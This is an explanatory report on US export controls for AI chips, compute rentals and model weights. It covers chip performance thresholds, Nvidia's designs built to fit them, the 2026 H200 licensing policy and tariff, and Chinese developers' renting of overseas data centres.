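# Export and investment restrictions on AI computing and model weights, and how firms respond

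## What governments restrict, and the legal terms needed to follow it

Governments use export and investment restrictions to control who can obtain the means to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The main American rules date from October 2022, when the United States began requiring a licence, or government permission, to ship the most powerful AI processors to China. It has since extended the rules to memory chips and to data centres in other countries. For a while the rules also formally covered trained models, though not in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's own controls on technology exports. Chip designers, cloud operators, AI developers and investors, many of them in third countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, have to plan around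 these rules.

### Five things a government can restrict

Tarn, an imaginary AI developer, has forty engineers in Singapore and a parent company in Shenzhen, and it plans to sell a coding assistant. It can get what it needs in several ways, and the law treats each of them separately.

The simplest way to get AI computing is to buy AI chips, meaning processors powerful enough to fall under the US control entries for advanced computing. The chips are shipped to Singapore, and Tarn owns them. A government that wants to prevent this restricts the sale of the chips, much as it would with centrifuges.

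Tarn could also rent compute, the processing power that trains or runs a model. A data centre in Malaysia would own the chips, Tarn's engineers would log in from Singapore, and Tarn would pay by the hour. BIS used to advise that such rentals fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A BIS rule of November 2026 now covers large rentals.

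Or Tarn could skip most of the training by starting from someone else's model. If an American developer sends it the model weights (the numbers the model learned in training), Tarn can run the model on any suitable hardware, alter it and pass it on. If the developer sells only model access, Tarn's engineers send requests over a network and get answers back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what then crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to restrict this kind of access too, in an order to the AI developer Anthropic.

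Governments restrict investment as well as exports. An outbound investment rule bans a country's own investors from certain foreign deals or requires them to notify the government. Such a rule could apply if a fund in California wanted to buy a fifth of Tarn's shares. Governments also screen proposed foreign purchases of domestic developers.

Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips used or rented them in other countries, and the November 2026 rule is mainly an attempt to stop that, by the account of VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

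### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Very few companies can produce an advanced AI chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, an American designer, make up most of the world's AI compute. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor wafers and joins the finished processors to high-bandwidth memory. It has about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. MacroPolo, a think tank, lists the Dutch company ASML as the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. MacroPolo names Cadence and Synopsys as suppliers of chip design software.

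A government that can restrict what a handful of firms sell can therefore decide who gets new chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted on this from the start. BIS (2025) called it "extremely challenging" to make chips that exceed its 2022 limits without American technology, software and tools. But many of these firms are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so the United States needs either the cooperation of other governments or legal jurisdiction over goods made abroad. It has some cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, which have put advanced chipmaking equipment on their own control lists, and it claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule, explained below.

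This control is also mostly over the first sale, because buyers can resell a chip. In the same 2025 document, BIS conceded that its controls "have not entirely prevented" diversion, which is the movement of a legally exported item to a buyer or place that its licence or the law does not allow.

Model weights are a file, so governments have no factory or shipment to inspect. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. A theft can go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. Governments can watch the few developers able to train a leading model, but they have to act before the weights are stolen or released. Once a developer posts weights for anyone to download, making an open-weight model, nobody can recall them. Reddie gives this as the reason such models had escaped American export restrictions.

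### Which movements count as exports

The Export Administration Regulations set out the American rules. Their opening part, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), distinguishes whether BIS has jurisdiction over an item from whether a particular movement of that item needs a licence. Many goods fall under BIS jurisdiction but need no licence. Software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely count as "published" and, with a few exceptions such as some encryption code, fall outside BIS jurisdiction.

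American goods remain under BIS jurisdiction wherever in the world they are, so the definitions have to cover what happens after the first border.

| Term | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the United States, by freight or by network | A distributor in Texas flies servers to Tarn |
| Reexport | An item under US jurisdiction goes from one foreign country to another | A dealer in Dubai sells its American servers on to Tarn |
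| In-country transfer | The end user or end use changes within one foreign country | A bank in Singapore sells its old servers to Tarn across town |
| Deemed export | Someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | A chip designer in California shows controlled design files to a visiting Tarn engineer |

Letting the visitor look at the files, or explaining them aloud, counts as a release even if the visitor receives no document. The law treats the release as an export to the visitor's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who left China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Deemed exports cover technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run.

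Routing goods through a third country changes nothing. A crate that passes through Malaysia on its way to Shenzhen is an export to China.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

Suppose Tarn's parent designs an AI chip in Shenzhen and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, and no American company sells anything in the transaction. Under one long-standing test, BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. This chip might contain no American parts, in which case the test would not cover it.

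Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item based on how it was made. The rule applies if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use such equipment, so the rule covers advanced chips made in Taiwan.

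There are several foreign direct product rules, each covering a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses. The first big chip rule, in October 2022, added two, one for advanced computing items and one for supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

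### Who needs a licence, and who gets one

Tarn's address in Singapore does not help it much, because BIS also considers who owns a company. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that anyone sending advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction to a company needs a licence if that company, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain), has its headquarters in a restricted country. A restricted country is either Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (the regulations list these as Country Group D:5, which includes China).

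How much a licence requirement bites depends on how BIS reviews the applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to talk them out of it. Under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable products from the former to the latter for buyers in China and Macau. It expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies apply more readily when they have a chance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify among other things that:

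- American customers will face no delay;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay within half of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

The definitions matter because that change applied only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Tarn's parent in Shenzhen could therefore get case-by-case review for a batch of H200s, while Tarn itself, in Singapore, still faced a presumption of denial. A shipment straight from a Taiwanese factory to Shenzhen faced the same presumption because it was not an export from the United States. The requirement to ship through the United States also seems to have had a fiscal purpose. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects it to a 25 percent tariff that such chips incur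 on entering the country.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts some buyers by name through its Entity List. BIS defines the list as covering persons and addresses that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides whom to add. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how officials will review applications, and some entries cover far more than AI chips.

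A listed company could try buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's requirements to any foreign company at least half owned by listed entities. Six weeks later it suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

### Rules and letters

American agencies usually propose a rule and collect comments before issuing it, but export control law exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from this procedure. In this field, BIS usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published and allowed 60 days for comment, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

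BIS can give companies more time by setting a compliance date later than the date a rule takes effect. It did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme of controls on AI chips and some model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office. Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

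An is-informed letter is quicker and needs no publication. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes how BIS privately tells one company that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk, and that notice alone requires the company to get a licence for those sales. McPherson (2022) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD both received such notices about particular chips in 2022. A competitor that hasn't received a letter has no new duty, even if it sells something similar.

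### The aims governments give

The first stated aim of the restrictions was to keep the technology from China's military, and that aim has remained in the official texts since. BIS announced the October 2022 rule as a way to restrict China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The reasoning given in later rules is that advanced AI models need a great deal of processing power, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to transfer civilian advances to the armed forces.

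American officials also want to keep a lead in AI, and they have used this aim to argue for both looser and tighter rules. BIS justified the looser H200 policy of January 2026 by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. When BIS tightened the rules in November, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the step as protecting that leadership, VOA reported.

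Export controls aim to prevent misuse by a range of actors, not just one rival state. BIS designed the AI Diffusion Rule to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). BIS justified the November 2026 rule by citing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and faster development of weapons of mass destruction.

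Governments also use controls to bargain. The United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries because it had promised to do so in a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). In December 2025, President Trump offered to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. China's government describes its responses as a defence of its rights and interests. In November 2026, its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

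### Chronology

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools bound for China.
- 23 July 2023: Japan adds advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list.
- 17 October 2023: BIS brings in less powerful chips and widens the licence requirement to 43 countries, by the count of Mondaq (2023).
- 9 September 2024: The Netherlands adds advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list.
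- 2 December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking tools.
- 13 January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect.
- April 2025: Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 come under a licence requirement for China, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).
- 13 May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US control on weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).
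- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes its extension of the Entity List to majority- and half-owned companies.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends that extension for a year.
- December 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to approved customers in China.
- 15 January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
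- 26 June 2026: News breaks that the department has freed a list of companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 without a licence.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.

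## How chip limits are drawn, and how designers build to them

BIS mostly identifies AI chips by measurements such as speed, and only occasionally by name. The limits are public, so a chip designer can make a product that falls just below them. Nvidia did this after the 2022 rule and again after the 2023 rule, and both times BIS responded by changing what it restricted.

### Total processing performance and density

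The main measurement is total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest product counts, as CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

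Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H100 performs half as many operations with 16-bit numbers, but each one counts double, so the TPP is about the same. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second, which assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations because the data contain many zeros. BIS uses the figure for dense data, where the chip skips nothing.

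The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. Tarn's parent in Shenzhen would need 67 H20s to match the raw arithmetic speed of ten H100s.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. According to CSET, the area includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks, and it covers only silicon with non-planar transistors (typically a 16-nanometre process or finer). The H100 has 814 square millimetres of logic and a density of about 19.4. The H20's silicon is the same size, but much of it is disabled, and its density is only 2.9.

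The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications for the fastest version of each chip, and TPP and density are calculated from those specifications. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads from its own memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
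| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### The 2022 limit and the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it both reached 4,800 on the performance scale and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS included link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results.

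But a chip had to reach both limits before the rule applied, so a designer only had to stay under one of them. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 and sold the result as the A800, then made the same kind of cut to the H100 to produce the H800. Neither chip lost any speed in the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI mostly uses. The H800's TPP was more than three times the 4,800 limit, but Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence.

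The slower links were a smaller handicap than BIS had hoped. BIS (2023) conceded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its mistake was to leave arithmetic speed unrestricted in any chip with slow enough links.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed criterion, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. That caught the A800 and the H800. BIS also added density as a criterion because it worried that buyers would use more chips, each below 4,800. CSET reasons that just cutting the TPP limit to 1,600 would also have caught old data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government didn't want to control. Density separates a modern, efficient chip from an older one with the same TPP.

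For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule produced these categories:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Any other combination | | Neither |

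Advance notice gave officials 25 days to decide whether the shipment could go ahead or needed a licence. BIS set looser rules for gaming chips, which needed only notice, and only at a TPP of 4,800 or more.

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The notice categories also let officials monitor chips just short of the licence limit. Nvidia needed neither a licence nor notice for the H20, because its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2.

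The new limits made the workaround expensive. To stay below a density of 3.2, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of logic, which is close to the largest area chipmakers can print at once. Nvidia therefore used as much silicon for each H20 as for an H100, but got only about a seventh of the arithmetic performance.

This time BIS had left memory bandwidth unrestricted, along with link speed, which it had just stopped measuring. The H20 has the H100's full link speed and faster memory. Memory speed matters a good deal when people use a trained model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. It often spends longer waiting for data from memory than calculating. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, called the H20 comparable to the H100, which was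 fair for its memory but far off for its TPP.

### The H20 licence requirement and the 15 percent arrangement

BIS closed this gap in April 2025 by notifying Nvidia directly, without publishing new limits. Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. ITIF reports that the sudden change cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. It also objected that Nvidia had designed the chip to meet the government's own requirements.

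The government changed course that summer. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, in exchange for export licences. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia said the government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation.

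There was little revenue to share. Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the third-quarter earnings call that H20 sales were about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

Unlike the earlier rules, the January 2026 rule gives weaker chips a better chance of approval. These chips still need a licence, but they qualify for the case-by-case review described in the previous section if they have a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

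The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it falls well within both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia had previously designed chips to meet export limits, but officials seem to have set this one to fit chips that were already on sale.

Other conditions make it hard to repeat the H20. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule, the new policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. An applicant also has to report the chip's specifications and explain any changes since its launch. The rule caps a model's exports to China and Macau at half of its American shipments, measured in total TPP since the model's first commercial shipment. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American shipments, so its cap would be zero.

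The independent laboratory that tests the chips must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself.

The applicant must also describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and physically protect the chips, and must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses. It must list the buyer's intended remote users that are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

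Analysts disagree somewhat about how many chips the cap allows. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), CNAS, a Washington think tank, starts from an estimate of two million H200s sold worldwide and assumes that 85 percent went to American customers, which gives a cap of 850,000. Adding AMD's chip raises the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. If the government also approved the H100 and the other chips within the limits, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS expects the cap to stay roughly flat because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), IAPS, an AI policy research group, expects the cap to grow by about 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off.

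These numbers are large compared with China's own chip production. CNAS estimates that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, though this figure is the average of two quite different forecasts.

### How the testing requirement triggers the tariff

The day after BIS released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff, according to CNAS. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the two narrow ranges that the tariff covers:

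- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which fits the MI325X.

The H100 has the right TPP for the first range, but its memory is too slow.

Nvidia owes the import tariff on H200s it sells to China, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because it has to bring them into the United States first. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face the presumption of denial described in the previous section, and the testing has to take place in the United States.

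The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, but not H200s bound for China. Importers can often reclaim a duty when goods leave the country again (a refund called drawback), but the president's proclamation rules this out. The government therefore keeps 25 percent of the value of every H200 that passes through the United States on its way to China.

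This is in effect an export fee, and CNAS suggests that the detour might be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. The president had promised a quarter of the revenue, and an import duty could collect it without looking like a tax on exports. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive in court, since federal judges have been sceptical of novel uses of tariff powers. But Nvidia and AMD, the companies with the clearest reason to sue, benefit from the sales. IAPS puts the maximum revenue at about $6.75 billion, which implies a price of around $30,000 a chip and a duty of $7,500.

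The tariff also affects trade unrelated to China. Mayer Brown points out that a company also has to pay it when importing these chips into the United States before selling them to a customer in France, for example.

### Is the January rule incoherent?

Chris McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the rule is incoherent and unenforceable. He says officials acknowledge in the rule that selling these chips to China is dangerous, then create a way to sell them. He argues that the conditions would block most or all exports if officials applied them faithfully, but would address none of the concerns behind the controls if applied loosely.

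The best example is the condition about American supply, which requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. McGuire thinks few exporters could credibly certify this while high-bandwidth memory is so scarce. CNAS adds that the H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as about three times short of demand, and the memory maker SK Hynix had sold out for 2026. On those figures, almost any new H200 made for China takes supply from an American buyer. An exporter could still make the certification honestly for chips already in a warehouse.

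McGuire also argues that the Commerce Department could hardly ever prove a certification false. This is more convincing for some conditions than others. A laboratory can check a chip's specifications before export, and BIS can compare a company's claimed American shipments with its sales records. As IAPS notes, an American customer whose order is late also has a reason to complain. But a foundry has no reason to report how it allocates its capacity.

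The conditions on Chinese buyers are much weaker. The most likely buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, and the US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. BIS would rely on these buyers to keep the Chinese military off their servers. Once the chips are in China, BIS has no practical way to see who logs in or where model weights go. IAPS argues that the threat to stop future sales is not very strong if a company can buy hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction. CNAS thinks technology for verifying a chip's location would help somewhat but couldn't stop remote use.

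The Commerce Department's published case for the revised policy is short. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. ITIF made the commercial argument more fully in 2025, warning that shutting out American firms creates openings for Chinese competitors.

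Some evidence supports the claim about changing technology. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. A fixed limit therefore falls further behind the leading chips each year. They also calculated that the change in policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If the limit stayed the same and the trend continued, the gap would return to its old size in about four years. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead in computing power would continue to grow if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling every year.

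All of this assumes that the limit stays fixed, but McGuire doubts it will. He warns that the same 50 percent formula, applied to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, could permit the sale of 2.5 million GB300s in 2027. He estimates that this would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent over what Chinese chips alone would provide. The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China but never got it.

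### What Nvidia shipped

The United States approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by November 2026. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

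Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products, including the H200, and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. Even if all the sales were H200s, at $30,000 each they would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the cap that CNAS estimated.

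That figure is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have booked some of those sales in earlier quarters or not booked them yet.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import restrictions could explain it. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* offers another explanation, that Nvidia took a tougher line on China after its longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, left earlier that month. The day before Kress spoke, the US government had tightened its rules on remote access and on chip exports to several countries, but it hadn't changed the licensing policy for direct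 sales of Hopper chips to China. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Nvidia could still get licences for the H20 and the H200, while its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred.

So the cap probably had little effect on the number of chips that reached Chinese data centres in 2026. Beijing's import policy and Nvidia's own decision mattered more.

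### Can a fixed limit avoid chips built just below it?

A government probably cannot set a chip limit that designers won't build to. If it permits every chip below some threshold, there is always a best permitted chip, and a designer with a large enough market will want to make it. The government can still influence how useful that chip is and how much it costs to make.

The A800 and H800 were very useful because Nvidia had to reduce only their link speed. The H20 was worse for training and wasteful to make, but good at running trained models. A limit on memory bandwidth would have made it worse at that too. Each additional limit restricts the designer further, provided that exceeding any one of them is enough to require a licence.

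Small chips are harder to control because the 2023 rule sets no density limit below a TPP of 1,600. In theory, a designer could use the H100's technology to make chips of about 81 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,580 each, and sell ten of them in place of one H100. Nvidia's L2, with a TPP of about 1,540, was in this range. CSET notes that BIS counts all the chips on one circuit board together, so the buyer would have to spread them over separate boards and pay for more cabling and power. That makes the workaround less attractive but still possible. A much lower threshold would cover these chips, but also the gaming chips and older hardware that BIS has tried not to restrict.

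BIS has also tried two approaches that don't depend on a fixed numerical limit. It can restrict a particular chip by letter, as it did with the H20. This works quickly but leaves designers unsure whether their next compliant chip will stay legal. It can also tie exports to domestic sales, as in the January 2026 rule. This removes most of the reason to design a special chip for China, but it may also give China large quantities of a much better one.

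McGuire would rather deny China all AI chips. Even then, BIS would have to define an AI chip, and unless the definition covered every processor, Nvidia could still sell China the best chip that fell outside it.

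## Renting chips abroad: ownership, location and remote use

The US chip limits apply when somebody ships a chip, so they don't by themselves stop Tarn's parent in Shenzhen from renting H100s in Malaysia. Chinese developers relied on such rentals for about three years. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large rentals, but it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

### How renting became the usual workaround

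The October 2022 licence requirement depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese group could avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this with an ultimate-parent test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The test covers chips "for an entity" with, for example, a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the seller ships them.

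The test still stops large orders. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which cites a House of Representatives disclosure of November 2026. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

But BIS did not say in 2023 whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. BIS's general advice on cloud computing suggested that renting was fine, and Chinese organisations made little effort to hide that they were doing it. In 2024 Reuters reviewed public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips or related cloud services, according to Verdict's *Chinese entities use cloud services to access restricted US AI chips*. Shenzhen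 University had spent about $28,000 through an intermediary to use A100s and H100s on Amazon's cloud. A research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on the Entity List, wanted 500 servers with eight A100s in each.

The big developers followed on a much larger scale. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved the training of their latest models to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting described in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. They leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, which could lawfully buy the chips. DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and could still train its models in China.

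American officials knew about these rentals and left them alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests they may have done so because renting from American cloud providers gives the US government a view of what Chinese companies are doing, keeps the revenue with those providers, and lets Washington threaten to cut off access later. This argument is weaker for a Malaysian operator than for Amazon, because the US government sees much less of what happens on the Malaysian company's servers.

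### How much compute China rents

Data centre operators rarely disclose their tenants, so researchers have to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. It projected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the South China Morning Post's coverage of the study. They imply that China rented about 22 percent of its AI compute in 2026 and would rent about 32 percent at the end of 2027.

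The institute estimated supply by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, measured in H100-equivalents (the chips' combined computing power divided by that of one H100). It published the forecast about three weeks before the new rule, so the 2027 figure is best read as what Chinese companies might have rented without the rule. The institute also used its findings to argue for tighter restrictions.

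Other estimates differ a good deal. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the same four sources of supply and estimated that China had about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 million, and rented more than a third of that. By November, ChinaTalk had a new model and put the rented share at about a fifth. Its estimate of the amount rented had risen, from a little over 800,000 H100-equivalents (a third of 2.5 million) to 1.2 million. The share fell because ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute China didn't rent had nearly tripled, an increase too large to explain easily by seven months of new chips.

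King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started instead from the capacity of the American cloud industry. She calculated that Chinese customers could be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute by renting even a modest share of that capacity. On the Institute for Progress figures, rentals add about 28 percent to the rest of China's AI compute. King's estimate depends on an assumed share, so it is better evidence of what the law allowed than of what Chinese companies rented.

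Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are in bigger clusters. The rented share rises to a third when ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it considers the minimum for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

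Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. ChinaTalk is inferring who the tenants are, but if it is right, American officials could affect most of this capacity by dealing with two companies.

### The guidance of May 2026

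The ultimate-parent test became uncertain when the government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had never operated. That rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips into another part of the regulations, as one piece of a worldwide licence requirement, so exporters had reason to wonder whether the older test still applied.

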